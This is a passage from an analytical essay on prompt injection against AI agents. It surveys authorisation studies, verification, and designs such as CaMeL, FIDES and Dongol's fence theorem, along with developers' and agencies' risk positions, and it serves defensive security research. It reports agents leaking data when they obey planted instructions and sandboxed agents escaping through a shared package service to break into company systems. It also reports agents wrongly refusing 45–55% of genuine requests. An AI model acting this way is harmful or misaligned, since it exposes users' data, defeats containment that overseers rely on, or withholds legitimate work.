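Agents also misjudged what they were permitted to do when nobody was trying to deceive them. In 300 scenarios, a user let the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, such as scheduling meetings. The colleague later asked for something outside that permission, such as forwarding a confidential file. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro complied in 29.9% to 36.2% of cases when this was the colleague's first request after the user gave permission. When it followed a series of ordinary requests, Claude complied in 7.0% of cases, while the other two still complied in about 24%. All three carried out more than 90% of permitted requests.

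The experiment closest to a data leak used 100 emails from colleagues. In each email, the colleague asked for an internal task that the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user had not authorised, such as telling a recruiter what someone is paid. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

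When the user added one sentence setting a limit, most of these errors disappeared, so an agent can be useful without making most of them. However, people rarely state such limits in advance, and no attacker was trying to bypass this one.

### How far checking removes the ambiguity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that a trusted verifier that correctly reports whether an action is appropriate would remove the ambiguity for that pair of states. For example, Ines's assistant could ask Owen directly whether he agreed. If he says he never did, the assistant can tell the thief's email from Ruth's.

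In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran experiments that come close to the two-state proof. They gave models the same claim, such as that someone had approved an expense, in a world where it was true and in one where it was false. In one test, they added authenticated evidence that the person making the claim had been given authority. This made Claude Sonnet 5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super choose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim was false, with a similar increase when it was true. The evidence made the models more likely to act but no better at telling the two cases apart, as one would expect when the text is identical.

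Zhu and colleagues then moved the check from the model to the tool that carried out the action. The tool required a cryptographic proof that the right people had signed the approval. When the proof was invalid, Nemotron and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the action more than half the time, but the tool never carried it out. A false claim could still pass the check if the attacker controlled a legitimate signer. Requiring signatures from two of three signers means the attacker has to control two.

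Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, applies the same idea to messages between agents. When one agent tells another that a person approved a refund, the sender attaches records from a log that it cannot alter. In a test with 712 false messages, the receiving software accepted 10, all of which cited real but outdated events, such as a program passing tests that it failed after a later change. Of 83 honest messages, the software accepted 69, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 2. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, so the figures cover only the kinds of lie that Ghosh anticipated. One of these kinds exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted an approval for $5 as support for a request for $50, so a check has to cover what the person approved as well as whether they approved something.

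Checks like these work only if the approval is recorded somewhere the attacker cannot write to. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that an attacker can invent any number of contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. This is true, but the defender can decide which facts matter. If the firm's rule is that the payroll file may be sent only with Owen's recorded approval, the assistant does not need to know whether Ruth's deadline is real or whether other clients have already sent their files. However, a genuine request without a recorded approval has to wait for a person.

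Agents also have to use the checks available to them. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in simulated payment, shopping, work and other applications, where an attacker posed as someone the user trusted. The agents could verify claims, for example by contacting a relative, but every model checked fewer than 32% of the suspicious claims in the main Chinese-language test. Attacks succeeded in 16.9% of those tasks against GPT-6, the most resistant model, and in 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The success rate rose sharply at the difficulty level where the agent could no longer contact anyone, but the attacker also knew more about the user at that level, which may explain part of the rise. At the highest level, accomplices answered the agent's enquiries and confirmed the lie.

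These results show the trade-off between the two errors. GPT-5.4 was among the hardest models to deceive, with 18.1% of attacks succeeding, but it refused 45.0% of genuine requests. Extra safety instructions cut successful attacks to 0.6% but raised wrongful refusals to 55.0%. However, He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to check claims before acting. Successful attacks fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, and the trained model refused only 5.0% of genuine requests. Many of its earlier errors therefore came from failing to check claims, which the theorem does not make inevitable.

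Asking the user is a weaker check if the agent supplies the explanation. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that forge the information about who wrote a piece of text. Three programming agents asked for approval before running a command, but the explanation they showed the user repeated their mistake about where the text came from, so the user would probably have approved it. In the payroll case, Owen's answer is a better check than Ines's approval, because he knows whether he agreed and she may know only what the assistant tells her.

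### Whether the wrongful action is a leak

The headline figures include outcomes other than data exfiltration. Most of the experiments on forged and persuasive emails counted any unauthorised message from the assistant as a successful attack, and many of those messages only confirmed attendance at a meeting or receipt of a document. He et al. count either lost money or leaked information as success, but a refund paid to the wrong person need not reveal anything private.

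The proof covers any action, including the disclosure of a payroll file. But how much it matters in practice depends on how often an assistant has to disclose private data on the basis of an unverified claim. Ines could forbid her assistant to email payroll records at all and send them to Ruth herself once a year, which would set q to zero for this action with almost no extra work. A refund desk could not set q to zero and stay open.

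Other agents are more like the refund desk, because their job is to disclose information. A customer service agent has to tell people about their orders, and an impostor may know the customer's name and address. Companies verify identity by making customers log in, but a thief with the password still gets through. The argument that useful agents carry the risk is strongest for jobs like this, where private data must go to outsiders and proof of identity is imperfect.

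It also supports a change in what developers try to detect. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, looked at the injection tasks in two common sets of agent tests, AgentDojo and WASP. In every task, the attacker wanted an action that a real user might plausibly request. They agree with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian that the content of a request cannot separate routine work from an attack, but they argue that information about who authorised it can. A harness does not have to understand Ruth's email to record that Ines asked for a summary and that Owen has approved nothing.

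## The view that system design can prevent the leak

A phone's owner can install a game from an unknown developer because the operating system controls which files the game may open. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes similar control over an AI agent's model, using a runtime monitor that allows or refuses each tool call according to a policy. The user, an administrator or the developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can extend it. The monitor can offer a guarantee only if the agent cannot alter it and every action passes through it, which security engineers call complete mediation. Security then no longer depends on the model's resistance to injection, though that resistance still helps.

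Complete mediation is hard to achieve in a large system. During internal tests at OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes had limited network access but shared a service for downloading software packages. Without direction from any outsider, they used that service to reach the internet, then broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the incident as a failure to apply known principles, because an indirect route bypassed the restrictions, and not as evidence that containment cannot work. That reading is fair, but the incident also shows that a theoretical guarantee depends on someone finding every such route.

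Meta's Agents Rule of Two is the simplest design of this kind. It limits a session to two of the rule's three properties, so its protection does not depend on the model detecting an attack. One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that reads the open web and knows the user's personal details. A person must confirm every booking, and the assistant may open web addresses from trusted sources but not addresses composed by the model, which could contain the user's data. A research assistant that browses freely works in a browser with no saved logins. A programming agent with access to company systems can run without approvals if a filter admits only text by known authors.

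The rule is crude because it restricts whole sessions. Ines's assistant needs all three properties to answer a single enquiry, so a person would have to approve each reply. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits badly with some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, where asking for approval is disruptive. A less restrictive design has to control how data moves within a session.

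### Separating the planner from untrusted text

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, carries out the tool calls. It stores untrusted text under names such as VAR1, so the privileged model can refer to the text without reading it.

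If Ines asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email as VAR1 and reports only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, so the controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to Ines. Any instructions planted in the email have reached only the quarantined model, which has no tools. They can still make the summary false or turn it into a message that tricks Ines into copying her data to an attacker's website.

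The protection fails if free text from the quarantined model reaches the privileged one. Willison allows an exception for answers that software can check against a fixed list, such as a set of categories. He called his proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one mistake in passing text around would defeat the protection.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle behind such designs as a requirement that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. One of their six patterns is plan-then-execute, in which the model lists its tool calls before reading anything untrusted and cannot add to the list later. For example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her manager,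 and the assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the manager. Text planted in a calendar entry can change the email's contents but not its recipient.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control flow integrity from data flow security. Control flow integrity means that untrusted data cannot change which actions the agent may take, in what order or under what conditions. Data flow security means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the values those actions use, such as a file name or an address. A fixed plan provides control flow integrity but not data flow security.

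The dual-model pattern has the same gap. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind gave the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes. Someone who can write in the notes can make it return a different address, and the privileged model will send the document there even though the attacker's text never reaches it.

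### An email reply in CaMeL

The Google DeepMind researchers' solution was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. It extends the dual-model pattern by recording where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

Suppose a stranger writes to Ines's firm to ask for its price list, and Ines tells her assistant, "Reply to the latest enquiry with the document it asks for." The price list is public, but only Ines and Owen, the owner, may read the payroll file. The privileged model sees Ines's sentence and nothing from the mailbox. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, along these lines:

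```
email    = get_latest_enquiry()
name     = ask_quarantined_model("Which document does this ask for?", email)
document = get_file(name)
send_email(recipient=email.sender, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is also ordinary software, runs the program line by line and tags every value with what *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) calls "sources" and "readers". The email's source is the stranger. The file name came from the email, so it has the same source. The document's tags include the list of people who may read it.

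Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the call, its arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny". Suppose the firm's policy requires every recipient of a document to be one of its permitted readers. Anyone may read the price list, so the interpreter sends it.

Suppose the email contains planted instructions. If they tell the assistant to search the mailbox, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one. The instructions could instead make the quarantined model answer that the email asks for the payroll file. The plain dual-model design would then send that file to the stranger. In CaMeL, the interpreter fetches the file but finds that the stranger isn't allowed to read it, so it either blocks the transfer or asks Ines for approval. Unless she approves, even an attacker who completely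 fools the quarantined model can obtain only documents that the policy lets a stranger read.

This protection depends on correct tags and a sound policy. If someone marked the payroll file as public, CaMeL would send it. If Ruth, the accountant, were allowed to read the file and a thief had broken into her mailbox, an email sending it to her would pass the check, and the thief could read it. Willison quotes CaMeL's designers as writing that prompt injection attacks are "not fully solved". Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and people who have to approve too many actions tend to stop reading the requests.

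CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that runs before the program does. Their software maps every path the program could take and tests the map against rules, such as one that forbids sending messages to an address from an untrusted source. The program above would break that rule because its recipient comes from a stranger's email. The checker describes the path that breaks the rule so that the privileged model can try to repair the program. When a program contains loops, the map includes some paths that the program could never take. This keeps the check cautious, but it sometimes rejects a safe program.

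### Labels for trust and secrecy in FIDES

In CaMeL, the privileged model must write the whole program before any of it runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the model choose one action at a time. Information-flow control labels data by source and secrecy, and blocks actions that would move it where its labels forbid.

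A label in FIDES records whether a piece of data is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if every source is trusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ines, Owen and Ruth may read the accounts, and Owen, Ruth and Martin may read a tender, then only Owen and Ruth may read a summary of both. The summary counts as untrusted if either document came from an outsider. Because it is hard to tell which parts of the context window influenced a model's output, FIDES by default gives the output the combined label of everything in the window.

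The monitor can apply two rules before a tool call. An integrity rule allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it and the values it uses came from trusted data. A confidentiality rule allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. With the confidentiality rule alone, a stranger could still trigger a message, but the message could contain only data that its recipients were already allowed to read. Developers can loosen the integrity rule, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the body.

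Under the integrity rule, once a stranger's email enters the context window, everything the model produces counts as untrusted, so Ines's assistant can no longer send anything. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL and FIDES both use the dual-model pattern to keep untrusted data away from the planner. FIDES hides only data that would make the label stricter, so the model can still read trusted results directly.

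If the model needs information from the email, it can query a quarantined model that answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES records that form in the answer's label. A policy can then let even a consequential action depend on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email, because the sender controls only one bit. The model can also open the email itself, but its later actions are then restricted.

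Costa and colleagues prove that checks of this kind can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of private data to places where an outsider could read it. The agent may still reveal private information through its choice of actions. For example, if it sends a standard acknowledgement only when the firm's bank balance is above a certain figure, the recipient can learn something about the balance from the message's arrival, even though the message contains no private data.

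### Why noninterference is too strict

A stronger definition, noninterference, would rule out the acknowledgement too. It requires that two runs of the agent look identical to an outsider if they differ only in the private data.

Useful assistants often fail this test while doing their job. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that sends its user's free times to anyone who requests a meeting. The user wants this, but the replies depend on a private calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference. Costa and colleagues calculate that, once an agent had called a tool that might read private data, enforcing noninterference would essentially mean blocking every tool whose effects an outsider could see.

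One remedy is a release policy, which lists what the agent may disclose. Somebody has to write one for each task, and the list does not show what extra information the agent disclosed because of a prompt injection. Another approach is to call an agent insecure whenever it obeys a planted instruction, but this counts cases where the injection reveals nothing extra. If a stranger's email makes the meeting assistant send the calendar, for example, the stranger learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

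### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, defines an agent's security relative to a reference agent. Both have the same plan and runtime monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if prompt injection lets an attacker learn only what they could also learn from the reference agent.

The idea comes from research on processors. A modern processor saves time by guessing which instructions it will need next and starting on them early, and attacks such as Spectre use those guesses to extract secrets. Researchers compare a program run this way with the same program run strictly in order, and attribute a leak to the guessing only if it doesn't occur in the in-order run.

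To make the comparison exact, let a and b be two possible values of the user's private data. An agent separates a from b if an attacker can send it something that makes the messages the attacker gets back differ between the two values. Relative security requires that, for every a and b,

real agent separates a from b ⇒ reference agent separates a from b

The attacker may send the reference agent a different email from the one that worked on the real agent. The meeting assistant therefore passes when a planted instruction makes it send the calendar, since a genuine request would make the reference agent send the calendar too. If the assistant also holds a password reset code and the planted instruction makes it include that code in the reply, it fails, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

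Dongol points out a weakness in relative security. Suppose an agent's job is to tell visitors whether they have guessed a gate code correctly, and an injection makes it send the code. For any two codes, the reference agent gives different answers if the visitor guesses one of them. The compromised agent therefore meets the definition, although honest use would have revealed only whether one guess was right. A stricter version of the definition rules this out by requiring the reference agent's input to be independent of the secret.

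The definition measures only what an injection adds to the disclosures already in the plan. An assistant whose plan sends the calendar to everyone satisfies the definition, because the reference agent does the same, so someone still has to decide whether the plan itself is acceptable.

### The fence theorem

Dongol's first example is an agent that looks up its user's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The plan makes no outside calls, but the agent has a tool for fetching web pages. A planted instruction makes it fetch a page from the attacker's website, using an address that contains the account number. The reference agent never fetches anything, so this "leaky summariser" fails the test.

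In the "fenced summariser", the monitor removes the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model may still follow the instruction and request the page, but the monitor blocks the request, the attacker sees nothing, and the user still gets her summary.

The fence theorem generalises this example. An agent is relatively secure if the monitor responds to the first read of untrusted content by permanently removing every tool that an injection could call. This holds for every plan, even if the attacker chooses which text the model treats as an instruction and when the model follows it. A model that follows injections more readily therefore does not weaken the result. Such an agent also satisfies the stricter version of the definition that handles the gate code.

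The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent that has the same private data and receives the same emails. The two agents take the same steps, except when the real model obeys a planted instruction. The monitor then silently refuses the call, and the reference agent waits. Afterwards, the two agents take the same steps again. The attacker therefore receives the same messages in the same order from both, so the real agent reveals nothing about the private data that the reference agent would not also reveal.

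The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- Each planted instruction produces a single tool call, and the fence covers every tool that such an instruction could call.
- The timing of the model's obedience follows a schedule fixed in advance, so it does not depend on the private data or on the monitor's answers. The contents of a planted call may depend on any data the agent holds.
- All tool calls and all reads of untrusted content go through the monitor, and an outsider cannot see its refusals.
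- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages but not their timing.

The restrictions also apply to the user's own task. If the task requires sending a reply after reading an email, removing the sending tool blocks the reply. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent works under the same restrictions. A monitor that refused every tool call would therefore satisfy relative security, even though the agent could do nothing.

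### Where to put the fence

For the summariser, the theorem proves what we would already expect from Willison's trifecta. Dongol's other examples are more informative because some are designs that look almost as safe but still leak. Three of the examples differ only in when the agent gives up its sending tool.

| Design | Order of steps | What a planted instruction could send |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read the email, read a secret, give up sending | The secret |
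| Middle fence | Read the email, give up sending, read a secret | Private data already in memory |
| Early fence | Give up sending, then read the email | Nothing |

With the middle fence, the agent can still leak data even though it gives up sending before it looks up anything secret. It may already hold data from an earlier session, and the model can obey the email as soon as it has read it. Processors can use a similar barrier just before the instruction that would leak. An agent's fence has to come before it reads the email, because a planted instruction can add its own leaking call at any moment after that.

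An agent that handles one email after another needs its tools back for each new task. In one of Dongol's examples, the monitor restores the sending tool when the next task begins, while the previous email is still in the context window. The model then follows the instructions in the old email and sends out the new task's private data. The monitor prevents this leak if it restores the tool only when it also starts a fresh session, which clears everything the model has retained from untrusted content.

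A system can ask for the user's approval instead of removing the tool, but how well this protects her data depends on what she approves. Suppose an agent reads an email, shows the user a reply and sends it once she agrees. If her approval permits the next message, whatever it contains, a planted instruction can make the agent send her private data to the attacker after she approves but before the reply goes out. The injected message also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply she wanted to send.

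If she instead approves the exact message and recipient, the monitor blocks any injected message that differs from the approved one. Dongol proves that this design is relatively secure against an attacker who sees only the contents and order of messages, provided that the model does not keep following instructions forever. Every approved reply still goes out. A small leak remains for an attacker who can measure time. If the private data equals the approved reply, the injected copy passes the check and arrives one step early, so the timing reveals whether the two match.

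Dongol also tests a simplified version of CaMeL's tags. If a monitor blocks every request to send a private value to an outsider, the agent is secure whatever the quarantined model does, but the monitor also blocks the reply that the user wanted. Data leaks again if the attacker can see the blocked requests, for example in an error message.

Data can also leak when the plan chooses between two harmless messages based on the quarantined model's answer. Suppose that model can read the firm's notes, which include a four-digit alarm code, and the plan replies "yes" or "no" depending on its answer. Neither word is private, so both pass the tag check, but a planted instruction can make the answer depend on the code. Each reply then reveals one bit, and fourteen well-chosen questions can identify the code among 10,000 possibilities. CaMeL has a stricter mode, designed to close this channel, that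 also tags values with the conditions that led to them. Dongol has not yet analysed this mode.

### What the proof leaves out

The theorem does not cover agents such as Codex, whose model chooses every call. These agents have no plan before they start reading, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. This is the most important gap for today's general assistants, whose appeal is that users can give them a goal without knowing the steps.

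For some requests, nobody could write the steps in advance. Costa and colleagues mention a user who asks an assistant to complete the tasks due today on her to-do list, so the assistant must read the list to find out what to do. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, give the example of debugging, where a programmer cannot know at the start which files an agent will need to read, change or run. Even a missing software package can break a fixed plan. They conclude that general agents have to revise their plans and policies as they work, which gives untrusted data a way to influence both.

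A plan can include branches for different situations, but these soon make it large. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with an average of about five tool calls and four branches in the office-style tests that researchers had used for CaMeL. An attacker could not add a step, but could mislead the model that reads the screen into taking the wrong branch. Policies helped little, because a click has no fixed meaning that a monitor can check, and the same click might close a notice or open a malicious website.

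Guarantees are still possible for agents that choose their actions as they go. Costa and colleagues' result on explicit secrecy covers an agent whose model picks each call after reading the previous result. A developer can also add a monitor that refuses forbidden calls, whether or not anyone has proved relative security for the agent. But the agent quickly loses the tools it needs. A browsing assistant that lost web access at its first untrusted page could not read another.

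Some designs try to keep the agent more flexible. In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), separate worker agents read untrusted content and return only values in a declared format, so the main agent can choose its next tool without reading the original text. With this isolation alone, attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time in their tests. Xiang and colleagues suggest letting a model judge proposed changes to a plan, but showing it only short, structured descriptions. These measures greatly limit an attacker's influence, but security again depends partly on how a model behaves.

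The theorem also does not cover tools whose reply depends on the call. In Dongol's model, a call returns only whether the monitor allowed it, and all outside text arrives through separate reads. A real search engine receives the query before it replies, so an attacker who runs one may learn private data from the query and can tailor the reply to it. General assistants constantly use such tools, including web search and other companies' services.

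Timing is a smaller gap, because the timing of a reply usually reveals much less than a stolen file. The number of messages can also reveal information. If a planted instruction makes the agent fetch a permitted page only when a secret has a certain value, the attacker learns something about the secret from whether the request arrives. The basic version of the theorem does not count this as a leak, because it compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker.

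The theorem also does not cover harm that involves no leak. A fence around the tools for deleting files and making payments would stop planted calls to them, but Dongol proves nothing about whether an agent's actions are correct.

Finally, a monitor needs a policy that matches what the user wants. A developer can write one for a phone app, which has a fixed purpose, but a general assistant receives a new task with each request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists translating such requests into exact, checkable rules as an open problem. If another language model wrote the rules, the policy would be unreliable, however strictly the monitor enforced it.

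Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, but are more optimistic about agents with narrower jobs. They think an email assistant's choice of actions should rarely depend on untrusted text, so fixing the plan first would do little to limit it on most requests. For example, Ines's firm could protect the request "Reply to the latest enquiry with the document it asks for" with a fixed plan and a rule about who may read each document. A plan can't be fixed first for "Deal with whatever has come in this morning", because the assistant has to read the mail before it can choose what to do.

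## The view that the risk can be managed but not removed

OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser has an agent mode for open-ended requests like that one, in which it can read pages, click and type wherever the user is logged in. Fortune (2025) reported that after Atlas launched in October 2025, researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent. In its December 2025 post, OpenAI called prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved and said that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult.

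Other large developers and several governments' security agencies take a similar position. They expect some attacks to succeed, so they try to make this rare and limit the damage. They disagree about how much remaining risk is acceptable.

### Training a model to attack the agent

OpenAI's method starts with a second language model that writes attacks. The company trains this attacker by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success over many attempts. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of how the browser agent would act and reason in response. The attacker revises its draft and tries again several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders cannot see the agent's private reasoning, and OpenAI hopes that access to it will keep its attacker ahead of them.

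Reinforcement learning suits this task because a realistic attack may take dozens of steps, and whether it worked is clear only at the end. The attacker found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. In the example OpenAI published, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

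OpenAI retrains the agent against the attacks that still work, and it released one retrained version to all Atlas users. It also looks for weaknesses outside the model, such as in its monitoring or the safety instructions it adds to the context window. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the updated agent noticed the resignation email and asked the user what to do.

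OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker that the company trained alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for causing failures, and the defenders earned them for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks, so each side had to keep improving. In tests of indirect prompt injection against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that people consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. This result suggests that they no longer do, at least in scenarios like these.

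OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only about 0.05% of the attacks that GPT-Red entered directly into the chat. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports an average failure rate of 3.77% when the instructions were in content that the agent processed, which is the kind of attack that someone like Ines faces. The 0.05% figure also comes from tests with the same attacker that helped to train the model, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

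### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Google runs a similar cycle. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The company collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variations on them, and uses these to retrain both Gemini and the classifiers around it. Because retraining is slow, Google also has deterministic rules that its staff can change quickly, such as which tools the assistant may use one after another.

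An attack has to get past every layer to succeed, which Google (2025) says pushes attackers towards methods that take more resources or are easier to detect. A second layer helps only if it catches attacks that the first misses. If two layers each miss one attack in ten and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. But Google trains several of its defences on variations of the same attacks, so they may miss some of the same ones.

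Microsoft focuses more on what happens after an injection succeeds. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) calls the risk "inherent" and says it does not rely on blocking every injection. It tries to design its products so that a successful injection does no harm, for instance by restricting which files the assistant may use and blocking known ways for data to leave. Where neither measure is enough, it asks for the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security.

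Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, gives the clearest account of why limits on damage matter. It divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage the failure could do. In the simplest terms,

expected harm = chance of a leak × damage from a leak

Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have steadily made leaks less likely, while the damage a leak can do grows as agents become more capable and gain more access. If training makes leaks ten times rarer but each leak exposes ten times as much, the expected harm is unchanged.

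Anthropic writes that protection inside the model "will never be 100% effective", and one of its own exercises shows why. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The instructions came from the user, so even a model that perfectly distinguished her words from a stranger's would have been no safer. Blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped the leak whatever the model did.

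In similar advice for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C tells developers to assume that an injection can do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, while Ines's assistant is reading a stranger's email, it would have only the tools that her firm would give the stranger. David C also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

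Supporters of secure system design recommend much of the same engineering, but these developers expect something different from it. A fence or a label can guarantee that a particular leak will not happen, but the developers also sell agents for tasks where no such guarantee is available. For those tasks, they rely on making attacks less likely.

### How much risk is acceptable

In their posts, neither OpenAI nor Google says what level of risk would be too high. OpenAI promises to reduce the risk over time and eventually wants people to trust the agent as they would a capable, security-aware colleague. Google measures how much each new defence improves on the last.

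Anthropic is more explicit about the trade-off. In November 2025, it wrote that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk", while announcing that it would offer its browser agent to more customers. Six months later, it argued that agents had become so useful that the balance "tips heavily toward adoption", provided developers can limit the damage. Its own staff now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which Anthropic says it would have rejected outright a year earlier. But in April 2026 it judged that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do too much damage for a general release.

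Security agencies are much stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It says they should never give an agent broad access, especially to sensitive data, and should consider whether they could simplify or drop the task instead. Earlier advice from one of the co-authors, the National Cyber Security Centre, was less categorical. Written by David C, it said that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*, the consulting firm Gartner has advised companies to block AI browsers altogether.

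These positions would lead to different decisions about Ines's assistant. Payroll records are sensitive, so the agencies would keep the assistant away from them. Under Anthropic's reasoning, the assistant could probably have access if something outside the model stopped the file from leaving. OpenAI's agent would have access to whatever Ines was logged in to, and would normally ask her before sending an email.

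Some of the disagreement comes from who is giving the advice. The agencies were writing partly for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, where a failure can do serious harm. The developers make money when people use agents, and they also see more of the benefits.

### The comparison with fraud

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as a form of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or doing something they shouldn't. The company's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble persuasive messages. They might look like ordinary office email and claim that someone has already authorised the request.

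Companies already have this problem with customer service staff. Some customers lie to get refunds, and some of the lies work, so the company's software limits how much any one employee can refund. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person in the agent's position would have, and giving the agent the same ones. ChatGPT, for example, checks whether following a link would send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either shows the user what would be sent or blocks the link.

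Microsoft has applied the comparison literally. When its email security service detects a prompt injection in a message, it treats the message as phishing and quarantines it, as Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains. This should catch crude attacks, but OpenAI says filters usually miss well-developed ones.

The comparison with fraud works best for lies that a careful person might also believe. Anthropic says a human contractor would have followed the prompt used to steal one of its employees' credentials, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund clerk would be in the same position.

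The comparison fits OpenAI's own demonstration much less well. A human secretary asked to write an out-of-office message would not resign on the boss's behalf because of an instruction in an email. The agent mistook who was giving it orders, which people rarely do. The Decoder objects to the comparison on these grounds, arguing that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that the developer ought to fix. That is a good reason not to excuse the flaw as normal, but it doesn't justify rejecting the controls that OpenAI borrows from fraud prevention, since a refund limit works whatever caused the mistake.

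### Who has to manage the risk

The Decoder also argues that the comparison moves responsibility from OpenAI to its users. Some of OpenAI's advice supports this complaint. OpenAI tells people to use the agent while logged out where possible and to check each confirmation request carefully. It also tells them to avoid broad requests, such as asking the agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed, which is almost exactly what Ines wants from an assistant.

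It is also hard for people to keep checking confirmation requests carefully. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as the number of requests grew. It responded by restricting what the agent could access, which let it cut requests by 84%.

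The complaint is less fair to OpenAI's approach as a whole, because OpenAI itself retrains the model and checks links. It applies more clearly to business products that customers have to configure. In a June post, Microsoft (2026) describes a finance team whose agent uses another company's tool. Someone changes the tool's description, and the agent starts sending out invoice data. Microsoft says the attack exploits no vulnerability in Copilot itself, and lists products and settings that could stop it. It advises customers to require human approval for high-impact actions and to apply "least agency", which means limiting how much an agent can do on its own as well as what it can access.

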